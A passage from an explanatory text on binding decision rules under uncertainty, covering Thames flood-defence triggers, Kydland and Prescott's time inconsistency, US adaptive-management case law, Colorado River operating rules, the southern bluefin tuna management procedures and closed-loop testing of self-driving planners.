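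In the unstable system, waiting means choosing u = 0 while the deviation keeps growing. With actions up to 5, a controller can safely wait one step for a better reading only if x is below about 15.8, and two steps only if x is below about 12.4. At x = 19, waiting one step takes the system past 20 whatever the disturbance. Acting at once therefore sometimes keeps more options open than waiting, so a planner has to compare what each choice would rule out.

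Hard limits and option value suit different decisions. A filter that enforces a hard limit may let a planner work right beside the point of no return, whereas option value gives a reason to stay further away. But option value also allows a large enough gain to justify an irreversible loss. That makes sense where people can compare the two, as they might with a dam's income and a valley's timber. A hard limit is better where no gain would make the loss acceptable to them.

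The hospital's database move needs a hard limit because the clinic has to open at 8 on Monday morning. If restoring the old records takes six hours and checking them takes one, the restoration must begin by 1 a.m. The agent should therefore not start any two-hour step after 11 p.m. on Sunday unless the restoration could begin before that step ends. If the agent runs into a problem at midnight, stops and calls a member of staff who doesn't reply until 2 a.m., it can no longer restore the records in time, even though it did nothing wrong while waiting. An instruction to stop and call is incomplete unless it also covers what the agent should do if nobody has answered by 1 a.m.

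## Rules for changing course and what makes them bind

The hospital's rule for Sunday night sets a time (1 a.m.) and an action (restoring the old records), but someone still has to carry it out. The agent may have copied 95% of the records by then, and the staff member on call may decide to give it another hour. She would be responding to new information, as a feedback policy should, but she might leave the clinic without records on Monday morning.

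A promise to adapt can fail because nobody acts on what monitoring shows, or because the people in charge can change their minds so freely that others take advantage. Planners use triggers to prevent the first failure, but triggers alone do little to prevent the second.

### Triggers and pathways

A trigger is a measured value, set in advance, at which an agreed change of action is due. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, build triggers into a method for planning flood defences and other long-lived works. For each possible action, planners work out its adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives. A sea wall reaches its tipping point when storm tides overtop it more often than people will accept. Planners then decide what to monitor and which reading should trigger the next action.

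The map of options resembles a metro plan, with actions as lines and tipping points as the stations where a line ends. In the paper's invented example, the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would each meet the targets for the rest of the century, and Action C would do so in all but one scenario. Action B would last about five years before planners had to switch again. The map lets planners see which routes each first step leaves open without committing to a whole route.

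Haasnoot and colleagues say that the date of a tipping point need only be roughly right, for example in about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60. That range is accurate enough if the next action takes five years to put in place, but if it takes 30, planners who rely on the middle estimate could be ten years late.

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how to turn a threshold into a date for a decision. Planners estimate when an indicator will reach its threshold, then subtract the lead time, which is how long the response takes to plan and build. At a steady rate of change,

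years left to decide = (threshold − present value) / rate of change − lead time.

Suppose the water level that matters is 30 centimetres below its threshold.

| Rise per year | Years until the threshold | Years left to decide, 10-year lead time | Years left to decide, 30-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 mm | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 mm | 20 | 10 | Ten years too late |

With a lead time of 30 years, doubling sea-level rise from 5 to 10 millimetres a year halves the time to the threshold and leaves no time to decide. Ramsbottom and Reeder therefore draw a band of uncertainty around the forecast and schedule the decision for the early edge of that band.

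Planners who use a trigger still have to forecast at least as far ahead as the response takes to carry out, which means decades for a large flood barrier. But they avoid choosing the response decades before they need it.

### The Thames Estuary plan

Thames Estuary 2100, one of the best-known plans of this kind, covers the tidal Thames from west London to the North Sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. Walls, embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, protect 1.42 million people in this area.

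The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, reports on ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood walls, how often the Barrier closes and public attitudes to flooding. The agency checks the indicators every five years and reconsiders the whole plan every ten. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds in the table, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the revised dates.

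| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 update | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 | A 1-in-1,000 water level at Southend above 5.24 m |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 | An average of 50 Barrier closures a year |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 | The lead time for the work |
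| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 | A 1-in-1,000 water level at the Barrier above 6.5 m |

A 1-in-1,000 water level has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. When the agency reviews the plan, it moves the dates but keeps the required defence heights. Approving the plan in 2012 therefore meant approving a rule, which the agency later applied when it moved the date from 2065 to 2050.

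Closures are limited because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides. But the number of closures varies too much from year to year to be a good trigger on its own. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year to mid-2014, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures. A trigger based on a single year would have required higher walls in 2014. A trigger based on an average over several years is steadier but responds later.

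The agency uses projections to deal with the delay. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that simulates many possible futures, combining sea level rise with storm surges and tidal cycles that last several years. Its results led the agency to bring the upstream date forward to 2050. In 2021 the agency had still found no statistically significant increase in closures, so it acted before any trend appeared in the record.

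Acting early makes the date depend on modelling assumptions. For instance, forecasters already predict almost all high tides to within 0.2 metres, and the agency assumes they will do so for every high tide by 2040, which would reduce the number of precautionary closures. The limit on closures is also a judgement, since Ramsbottom and Reeder's version of the plan allowed 70 a year. A reviewer who checks only whether the agency follows its triggers would miss both the modelling assumptions and the choice of limit.

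On the latest figures, the plan seems to allow too little time for its largest decision. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build. If it did, the decision would be due between 2020 and 2030 by the formula above, but the published date is 2040. Even if the work took only 20 years, the decision would be due between 2030 and 2040. Thirty years is plausible because the existing Barrier took about that long, counting from the 1953 flood that prompted it. The agency replied publicly that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

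The same report put closures at 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average, the Barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the date for raising the upstream walls.

It is also unclear who has to act when an indicator reaches its threshold. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences by number and 39% by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an Act of 1879 allows the agency to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to make owners do the work. Its target is to keep 98% of defences in the required condition, and the share fell from 98.6% to 97.5% between the first two reviews. The agency responded by giving priority to the substandard defences it maintains and working with the owners of the others.

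The agency can recommend a new barrier, but building one also depends on ministers finding the money. The Greenwich Wire gives the cost of the barrier as at least £20 billion. The IET, a British engineering institution, had earlier reported an estimate of £16 billion for the whole plan.

The number of homes in the area rose by 17% to 586,000 between 2009 and the 2021 review. London would probably have grown anyway, but each new home strengthens the case for protecting the area, and buyers can reasonably expect the government to agree.

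### When freedom to replan does harm

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Kydland and Prescott, uses a flood plain to show how such expectations can defeat a planner who makes no mistakes. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on the plain, but any houses built there would be worth protecting. To use invented figures, living on the plain is worth 30 million dollars to the people who might move there, floods would cost them 100 million, and defences would cost the public 60 million.

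If people believe the government will never build defences, they stay off the plain, because the 30 million they would gain by moving in doesn't cover a loss of 100 million. If they have already moved in, the government builds defences, because these cost 60 million and the damage would be 100 million. People can foresee this, so they move in. They gain 30 million, the public spends 60 million, and society is 30 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

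Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan at the start is never to build, but later it stops being the best choice, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Better forecasts would not help, since everyone in the example already forecasts perfectly.

Kydland and Prescott define discretionary policy as choosing the best decision given the current situation and a correct evaluation of the state at the end of the period. A receding-horizon controller with a perfect terminal cost does the same. This works in a chemical plant because chemicals do not respond to expected future actions, so the controller's model can predict the next state from the present state and action alone. On the flood plain, the next state also depends on what people expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational people, rather than the game against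 nature for which control theory was designed.

Planners can commit to a rule without returning to a fixed trajectory. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that a binding rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances. A rule could forbid all flood relief, or it could allow relief only for houses built before 2030.

We can see when each is better by adding an old town on higher ground that rising seas may expose to flooding. Defending it would again cost 60 million and prevent 100 million in damage. The chance that the town becomes exposed is p.

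| Government's position | Expected loss, in millions | Loss if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to decide each time | 30 + 60p | 60 |
| Bound never to build defences | 100p | 50 |
| Bound to defend only houses built before a set date | 60p | 30 |

The ban does better than leaving the government free to decide if p is below 75%, and worse if p is above 75%. The dated rule does better than both, because it responds to the sea without rewarding people who move onto the plain. But it works only because the people who wrote it foresaw the danger to the old town. If the town had faced a landslide instead, a rule about flood defences would not have helped, and a government free to decide might have saved it.

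Commitment is therefore most useful where people can profit by anticipating the response, and flexibility where the surprises come from nature. Many plans face both situations. On the Thames, the Environment Agency has to plan for the sea, which its intentions don't affect, and for property developers, who take those intentions into account.

The dated rule still needs something to make it binding, because once new houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect those as well. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building there. Such a law is easier to keep than a refusal to build defences, because officials enforce it before there are any residents to abandon. The Greenwich Wire reports that the Environment Agency has taken a milder measure, warning against ground-floor homes in planning applications near the Barrier.

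Changing the default can also help. The hospital could have the restoration start automatically at 1 a.m. unless two named people agree to stop it. The two could still respond to something unforeseen, but the staff member on call could no longer miss the deadline by doing nothing. Fisheries managers similarly define in advance the exceptional circumstances that allow them to depart from an agreed catch rule.

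### What American courts require

A court can make a trigger binding if someone sues over it. In the United States, environmental groups have brought such suits often enough to show what judges look for.

The leading case concerns the delta smelt, a small fish that lives only in the delta where California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. Pumps there send water south to farms and cities. The Endangered Species Act requires the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service to judge whether such operations would jeopardise a protected species, and in 2005 the agency concluded that the pumping would not. That conclusion relied on a table of triggers, including the number of smelt caught at the pumps. When a reading passed its trigger, a group of biologists would meet and could recommend less pumping, which a team of managers could accept or reject.

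In *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, Judge Oliver Wanger ruled that this was not enough. When a trigger was reached, people had to meet but did not have to protect the fish. Wanger accepted that an agency may choose adaptive management, but objected that without definite and enforceable standards, nobody could be reasonably certain that the fish would be protected. Later that year he limited the pumping until the agency produced a new opinion.

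The new opinion, issued in 2008, left room for judgement within a binding rule. The pumps can make nearby river channels flow backwards, which draws smelt towards the pumps. The agency set a permitted range for this reverse flow at sensitive times of year and let biologists pick the value within it as conditions changed. Wanger rejected much of that opinion too, partly because of how the agency had justified its numbers, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2014.

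Ruhl and Fischman, the legal scholars who coined "a/m-lite", read the federal court opinions on adaptive management to learn what survives judicial review. They published their results in 2010 and later extended the study to opinions issued up to the start of 2015. Judges had generally accepted the method itself. The plans they faulted tended to lack clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, or actions tied to those thresholds. An agency also could not meet a current legal standard by promising to adjust later. These cases are not a fair sample, because people sue over plans they dislike and can afford to fight. But judges found much the same faults that ecologists complain of.

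The outcome also depends on which law the challengers use. The Endangered Species Act, which applied in the smelt case, protects the animals themselves. It also applied in *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011), where the Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to end federal protection for Yellowstone's grizzly bears although a tree whose seeds they eat was dying off. The appeals court held that the agency could not answer scientific uncertainty simply by invoking adaptive management. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies only to study and disclose the effects of their actions. Under that law, in *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), another appeals court upheld a plan for up to 2,000 gas wells in Wyoming, under which protective measures would change with the monitoring results.

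The Supreme Court has since made challenges of the second kind harder. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies over the scope and detail of environmental reviews. The ruling does not remove the duties that decided the smelt and grizzly cases.

Courts strike down vague plans more readily than they enforce plans that agencies have stopped following. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Bureau of Land Management had written that it would monitor damage from off-road vehicles in one area and close it "if warranted". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was a statement of intentions that courts could not enforce. It also warned that enforcing such statements would lead agencies to write much vaguer plans.

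That warning matters because an agency that expects to be sued over its triggers has reason to set them at levels that monitoring is unlikely to reach. But the smelt case shows what can go wrong when triggers are unenforceable. A reviewer therefore needs to find out before approval which parts of a plan oblige someone to act, since it may be too late to add the obligation afterwards.

### Glen Canyon Dam

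The Colorado River has had a formal adaptive management programme since 1997, and it shows how a good trigger comes about and how little it may bind. Glen Canyon Dam, just upstream of the Grand Canyon, created Lake Powell when its gates closed in 1963. The dam traps sand that floods once spread along the canyon's banks, so the sandbars, which provide wildlife habitat and campsites for rafters, have been eroding. A committee of federal and state agencies, tribes, power customers and environmental groups advises the Secretary of the Interior on how to run the dam.

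In 1996 the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department's dam-operating agency, released a week-long artificial flood to rebuild the sandbars. Scientists had expected the water to lift sand that had built up on the riverbed over several years. Little had stayed there, so although sandbars grew, much of the sand came from other sandbars upstream. Later high-flow experiments, in 2004 and 2008, followed tributary floods that had just washed new sand into the river. In 2012 the department made this timing a standing procedure. When the tributaries have delivered enough sand, operators may release a high flow within months, before the river carries the sand away. The releases have to be repeated because the new sandbars also erode.

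Managers changed the rule after an experiment contradicted a model, which is how the founders of adaptive management intended it to work. But the rule left the final choice with the department. Reaching the sand threshold makes a release eligible, and officials weigh the effects on electricity, water deliveries, fish and other interests before they decide.

Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reports that the administration chose not to make water releases in 2026 that would have helped wildlife and recreation in the Grand Canyon, even though conditions met the scientific thresholds for them.

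The main reasons to withhold the releases are lost power and risk to the dam. The largest releases send water through outlet tubes that bypass the turbines, so that water generates no electricity. They don't usually change how much water leaves Lake Powell each year, but they temporarily lower the lake, and the turbines can't run if it falls too far. Inspectors also found damage in the tubes after a high flow in 2023. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced that Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the large reservoir downstream, had both just reached record lows. It emphasised water deliveries and protecting the dams, but it was describing general operations, not the missed releases.

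Walton argues that the administration put hydropower ahead of the canyon's ecology. Officials may have had good reasons to do so in a year of record lows. Still, the arrangement has the same weakness as the smelt table that Wanger rejected, because reaching the threshold starts a discussion without fixing its outcome. Officials are most likely to decide against the sandbars in dry years, when water and power are scarcest. A firmer rule could have set the lake level below which the department would cancel a release. Environmental groups could have argued about that level beforehand, and anyone could have checked in 2026 whether officials had kept to it.

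### Two-year rules for the Colorado River

The larger dispute on the Colorado is over how seven states and Mexico should share a shrinking river. Guidelines adopted in 2007 tied cuts to the level of Lake Mead. If the August forecast put the lake below 1,075 feet at the start of the next year, Arizona and Nevada would together receive 333,000 acre-feet less. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The first cut took effect in 2022 as written, without new negotiations.

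But the cuts were too small. The states had already needed to add drought plans in 2019, and they agreed to save more water in 2023. A binding trigger ensures that the response is on time, but not that it is large enough.

The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* describes the attempt to replace them, which began in June 2023. Officials evaluated six alternatives, but there was no consensus on long-term operations. On 21 August 2026 the department adopted a framework for 2027 to 2036 that sets a broad range of possible operations. The operating guidelines it issued within that range cover only 2027 and 2028.

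The department's stated reason is that it wants the flexibility to respond to the drought, to voluntary savings by the states and to any agreement they may still reach. The two reservoirs together hold less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill, so a rule fixed now for 20 years could soon prove as inadequate as the last one.

Critics see a failure to decide. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), a collection of papers by academics and former water officials, opens by saying that the governance system meant to adapt to changing conditions "has collapsed". Nevada has gone to court, joined by Arizona, and the group's chair, Doug Kenney, expects judges to take over from negotiators. The collection reports that the river's natural flow has averaged 10.3 million acre-feet a year over the past seven years, 32% below the twentieth-century average.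 The interstate compact of 1922 and the treaty with Mexico together allocate about 16.5 million acre-feet a year. No operating rule can supply the difference, so some users have to accept permanently less water.

Short guidelines make sense as a response to the weather, because snowfall does not depend on what anyone expects the department to do in 2029. But the states' behaviour does depend on such expectations, so Kydland and Prescott's argument applies to them. If a state thinks the next guidelines will take recent use as the starting point for cuts, it has a reason to keep using water, because saving now could lower its share later. A state that expects better terms from a court or a new administration has a reason to hold out. It is hard to establish whether any state reasons this way, but two-year rules give all of them more occasions to do so. Such rules are also little help to a city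 deciding whether to build a recycling plant that will take ten years.

A better rule would fix the formula for a long period and let its results vary. For example, the states could agree on what share of any shortage each would bear, and the Bureau of Reclamation could calculate the shortage each year from measured flows. That would keep most of the flexibility needed in the drought and remove much of the incentive to wait. The best defence of the department's decision is that this rule would require the states to agree on how to share shortages, which they have failed to do since 2023. A two-year rule may have been the most the department could adopt without imposing its own division of the river.

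### AI developers' promises to pause

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks with trigger-based rules: if tests show that a model has reached a specified dangerous capability, the developer is to have specified safeguards in place before going further. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promised regular public reports on risk instead, and kept a much narrower undertaking to delay development in some circumstances. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warned that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.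 Anthropic's reason is serious, since a developer that pauses alone does lose more as competition tightens. But that was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise that a developer can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection in the situation it was written for. A commitment to pause if named competitors also did so, with outsiders checking, would have met Anthropic's objection and been harder to abandon.

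## Testing a policy by simulating the whole loop

A binding rule can still be inadequate, as the Colorado River cuts were when they proved too small. Before adopting a rule, people can look for such faults by running it on a simulated version of the system for many simulated years. Fisheries scientists call this management strategy evaluation and use it to choose management procedures, which are pre-agreed rules that turn specified data into a catch limit.

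### Twenty years on paper

A simulated fishery is called an operating model. It includes the monitoring as well as the fish and the fleet, because the rule will have to work from error-prone surveys, without knowing the true size of the stock.

1. Build several operating models that fit the past data but differ on points scientists can't settle, such as how well young fish survive.
2. In one of these models, simulate a year's data collection, including its errors.
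3. Apply the candidate rule to the simulated data to get a catch limit.
4. Take that catch from the simulated stock, move on a year and go back to step 2, for several decades.
5. Repeat with new random errors, with the other operating models and with rival rules. Then compare how often the stock falls too low under each rule and how much fish the fleet lands.

Suppose a survey puts a stock at 100,000 tonnes. Scientists don't know whether the stock grows by 15% or 5% a year before fishing, or whether the survey is accurate or reads 50% too high. These possibilities combine into four operating models. Two candidate rules set the catch as a percentage of each year's survey estimate. The flat rule always uses 10%. The steep rule's percentage rises and falls with the estimate, so it is 5% at 50,000 tonnes, 10% at 100,000 and 15% at 150,000. The table gives the stock after 20 years as a share of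 its starting size, and the total catch in thousands of tonnes.

| Growth | Survey | Flat rule: stock | Flat rule: catch | Steep rule: stock | Steep rule: catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Accurate | 265% | 331 | 147% | 344 |
| 15% | 50% too high | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| 5% | Accurate | 36% | 128 | 61% | 114 |
| 5% | 50% too high | 12% | 88 | 43% | 78 |

A single forecast from the first row would show both rules working well. The other rows show that if growth is slow, the steep rule gives up 11% of the catch but leaves far more fish, over three times as many in the worst case. Managers can prefer the steep rule without deciding which model is right. A real evaluation would also randomly vary growth and survey errors and run each combination many times.

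### How southern bluefin tuna got a rule

Several countries fish for southern bluefin tuna, which spawn south of Indonesia and spend their early years off southern Australia. These countries set a total catch through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). By 2009 the stock's reproductive output, measured with extra weight for older and more fertile fish, had fallen to 10% of its level before fishing began.

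By then the commission could no longer agree on how much to catch. CCSBT attributes the breakdown to great uncertainty about the stock, conflicting views on how to resolve that uncertainty, and rival methods of assessing the stock. Members also had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit. They dealt with the scientific dispute by agreeing on a range of operating models that covered the plausible views, then looking for a catch rule that worked acceptably across the range.

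In 2011 the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted the Bali Procedure, which set catch limits for 2012 to 2020 using the catch rates of Japanese longline boats and an aerial survey of young fish. It originally aimed for a 70% chance of rebuilding the older fish to 20% of their unfished level by 2035. The tests simulated 40 years, although nobody expected to keep the same rule for that long (Davies, Preece and Hillary, 2015, *Meta-rules for implementation of CCSBT Management Procedure and consideration of exceptional circumstances*).

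CCSBT still assesses the tuna stock in full every three years. The assessment can show that the rule for setting the catch limit needs replacing, but CCSBT does not use it to calculate the limit. Northern cod assessors derived each quota from their latest stock estimate, so any argument about the estimate was also an argument about the quota.

The Bali Procedure depended on aerial survey data. CCSBT cancelled the 2015 survey, and Davies and colleagues warned that the procedure would be unusable without further surveys. They expected collecting enough data of a new kind might take six or seven years. The survey ended permanently in 2017 (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*, 2025). Scientists had already designed a replacement in 2015, after the commission's funding decisions (*Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program*, 2025). This allowed CCSBT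 to adopt a new rule, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019.

### The Cape Town formula

The new procedure uses three kinds of data to calculate a limit for each three-year period:

next limit = present limit × (1 + C + K) × G.

C comes from longline catch rates, K from the number of close relatives among sampled fish, and G from a count of two-year-olds. The figures below are from the version CCSBT specified in 2020.

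To estimate the number of two-year-old fish, scientists take a tiny piece of tissue from thousands of them and release them alive. A year later, they sample three-year-olds from the catch and look for matching DNA. If they tagged T fish, sampled S and found R matches, the estimate is T × S / R. For 2017, this was 6,480 × 11,932 / 67, or about 1.15 million fish.

The formula uses a five-year average that gives more weight to years with more matches, because their estimates are more precise. In 2020, only three years of estimates were available. The 2016 estimate of 2.27 million came from 20 matches, while the other two, both close to 1.15 million, came from more than 60 each. The weighted average was therefore 1.29 million. An average between 1 million and 2.6 million leaves G at 1, so tagging did not change the limit. Outside that range, a low average changes the limit more than a high one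 does. An average 20% below the range would cut the limit by 28%, while one 20% above it would raise the limit by 5%.

K depends on DNA from adults caught off Indonesia and juveniles caught off Australia. The fewer adults there are, the more often two sampled fish are parent and offspring, or half-siblings. A small population model turns counts of these pairs into a trend in the adult stock. While the stock is rebuilding, K is 1.25 times the amount by which the trend exceeds 0.1% a year, so adult growth of 4% a year adds about 5% to the limit.

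C depends on the four-year average of a catch-rate index. C is zero when that average is between 0.45 and 1.42. When the average is higher, C is 0.9 times the percentage by which it exceeds 1.42, so an average of 1.6 adds about 11%.

With those two increases and G at 1, a limit of 20,647 tonnes would rise by 16%, or about 3,400 tonnes. But the limit can change by no more than 3,000 tonnes at a time, so the new limit would be 23,647. This cap gives fleets some stability, and it also applies to cuts. If the count of two-year-olds fell 20% below its band and nothing else changed, the formula would produce a cut of about 5,900 tonnes, but the cap would allow about half of it.

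C and K shrink to almost nothing as the adult stock approaches its rebuilding target, because CCSBT wanted smaller changes in the limit once the stock had recovered. G is then the only part that can move the limit much, unless the adult stock drops back below the target.

### Performance in tests and at sea

Scientists tuned the Cape Town Procedure to give a 50% chance of rebuilding reproductive output to 30% of the unfished level by 2035. Half the simulated futures therefore miss the target, so they also had to check how badly the stock does in the worst ones. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2020), in *Meta-rules*, report that the procedure led to no catastrophic declines in pessimistic tests of the catch-rate data. It left more spawning fish than the alternative rules in the worst 5% of futures. It was also the least likely to require a cut soon after an increase, which fleets dislike.

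In 2017 scientists tested the Bali Procedure again on updated models, changing one assumption at a time. The table shows some of the results from Preece, Davies and Hillary (2017), *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations*.

| Change to the models | Chance of reaching the 2035 target |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Additional unreported catches | 80% |
| Half the predicted number of young fish for five years | 75% |
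| Aerial survey result for 2016 left out | 74% |
| Boats better at finding fish since 2008 | 73% |
| Aerial survey less precise than assumed | 72% |

Every result is above the required 70%, but leaving out one year of one survey raises the chance of failure from 12% to 26%. Much of the safety margin therefore came from one observation, and a single forecast would not have shown that.

The stock has since recovered faster than planned. The 2020 assessment put reproductive output at 20% of the unfished level, and the 2023 assessment put it at 23%. According to CCSBT, the 2026 figure is 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%. The stock is now projected to reach its target by 2028, seven years early, and CCSBT has agreed to raise the limit from 20,647 tonnes a year to 23,647 for 2027 to 2029.

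It is hard to say how much of the recovery is due to the procedures. The stock began to grow in 2009, before the first Bali limit took effect, and nobody can observe what it would have done under another rule. Fleets also reported catching less than the limit every year from 2017 to 2025, so the fish had more protection than the rule required.

There is better evidence that the procedures ended the deadlock over the total catch. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025) reports that members argued about how to divide the catch between countries, while the total followed the procedure as expected. An officer at Pew, an organisation that campaigns for such rules, called it the "gold standard" for tuna. The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, adopted its first management procedure in 2017, for northern albacore, and added others for bluefin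 in 2022 and northern swordfish in 2024.

### When events leave the tested range

A test covers only the conditions that scientists simulated, so CCSBT has a second set of rules, called metarules, for events outside them. Each year its scientific committee compares new data with the range that the operating models predicted during testing. A result outside the 95% range can count as an "exceptional circumstance", as can missing data, a change in how fleets fish, or a discovery about the biology of the fish.

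The committee then decides how serious the problem is. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* rules out "tinkering" with the limit through small adjustments. If the danger is that the limit is too high, the formula's result becomes a ceiling, and the committee recommends a cut of at least x%, choosing x after an urgent new assessment. The metarules specify who should act and in which direction, but not the size of the change. They also keep the formula's limit as the default unless the committee finds a reason to depart from it, whereas the triggers that American judges found too weak had no default.

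The committee found exceptional circumstances in at least six years (2014, 2015, 2016, 2019, 2025 and 2026) but did not recommend changing the catch limit in any of them. The 2019 case was still open in 2020 and 2021. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece and Davies, 2024) found none in its review for 2024.

Some alarms will happen by chance. If scientists check four independent data series against 95% ranges, at least one will fall outside its range in about 19% of years, even if the models are right. But chance doesn't explain most of the cases on record. From 2014 to 2016 the problem was unreported catch. Davies and colleagues explain that the original tests assumed exact reporting and that plausible amounts of unreported catch could undermine the rebuilding. In 2016 inspectors in the Tasman Sea seized 103 tonnes of undeclared bluefin from one vessel. The committee asked for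 better data, and the models used to test the Cape Town Procedure allowed for up to 2,000 tonnes of unreported catch a year.

The 2025 case shows that members who approve a rule of this kind also commit to paying for its data. CCSBT had reduced funding for gene tagging and changed the programme. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, argued that the changed data would no longer fit the procedure scientists had tested. If the changes continued, CCSBT would need a new procedure and new tests. The committee kept the limit but strongly recommended restoring the programme, according to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025). The cut also came at an awkward time, because tagging will have most of the influence on the limit once the adults have recovered.

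Catch rates caused the other recent cases. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places and seasons than they used to, so a statistical model fills in the gaps. In 2020 scientists found that the model had estimated very high catch rates in areas where nobody had fished, which explained a suspicious figure for 2018. CCSBT adopted a new method in 2022, but high estimates for unfished areas appeared again. The 2024 figure was the highest since the series began in 1969, and the four-year average of catch rates was the main reason the formula recommended the full increase of 3,000 tonnes.

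Scientists disagreed about the 2024 figure. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions from the Viewpoint of Implementation*, found that it "barely" lay inside the predicted range and saw no exceptional circumstance. Preece and colleagues placed it at the edge of the range or outside it, partly because boats may have started keeping more small fish. A year later the committee agreed that the 2025 figure was exceptional. It still kept the higher limit, because catch rates were trending upward and it judged the risk to the stock low.

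That reason is weak by itself because the catch rates are themselves in doubt, and rising catch rates also misled the northern cod assessors. Other evidence supports the higher limit more strongly. The close-kin counts in 2025 were within their predicted range, and the 2026 assessment estimated fishing pressure at 55% of the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch.

### Driving planners scored both ways

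Researchers who build self-driving software can measure how much closed-loop testing adds by scoring the same planner in open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, they compare the path it plans with the path a human driver took in the same situation. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its own actions.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers 15 seconds of simulated driving and depends on collisions, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

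| Planner | Match with human path | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based driver | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Learned forecaster | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Planner that simulates 15 options | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The same, with later path rewritten | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The rule-based driver is a formula more than 20 years old. It follows the middle of the lane, speeds up towards a target speed and slows down as the gap to the car in front shrinks. The learned forecaster is a neural network that receives the route and the car's own recent motion but no information about other vehicles. It had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, so a planner can match human paths very well without accounting for traffic.

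One reason for the reversal is that small errors compound in closed loop. An open-loop test starts each forecast from where the human driver actually was, while a closed-loop test starts it from wherever the forecaster's last plan took the car. In one example from Dauner and colleagues, each prediction extended the errors in earlier ones until the car left the road. The rule-based driver steers back towards the middle of the lane, so its errors stay small.

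The open-loop score also penalises valid alternatives. In the same example, the rule-based driver safely took a different lane from the human but lost marks because its path was far from the recorded one. A large enough distance reduces a scenario's score to zero. Making the rule-based driver accelerate much more gently raised its score for matching human paths from 38 to 48 but lowered its driving score from 77 to 54.

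The third and fourth planners show how little the later part of a plan can matter. The third generates 15 possible paths, simulates four seconds of each, picks the best and soon replans, much like receding-horizon control. For the fourth, Dauner and colleagues had a neural network rewrite only the part of each eight-second plan more than two seconds ahead. The plans' score for matching human paths doubled from 42 to 84, but the driving did not change, because the simulator steers by the first two seconds of each plan. When the network rewrote those two seconds as well, the driving score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58.

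Even the human's own path scores only 80 when other cars react, partly because the simulated car sometimes drifts off it. Most of the remaining loss probably occurs because the other cars no longer move as they did when the human drove, so the human's path is sometimes wrong for the new traffic.

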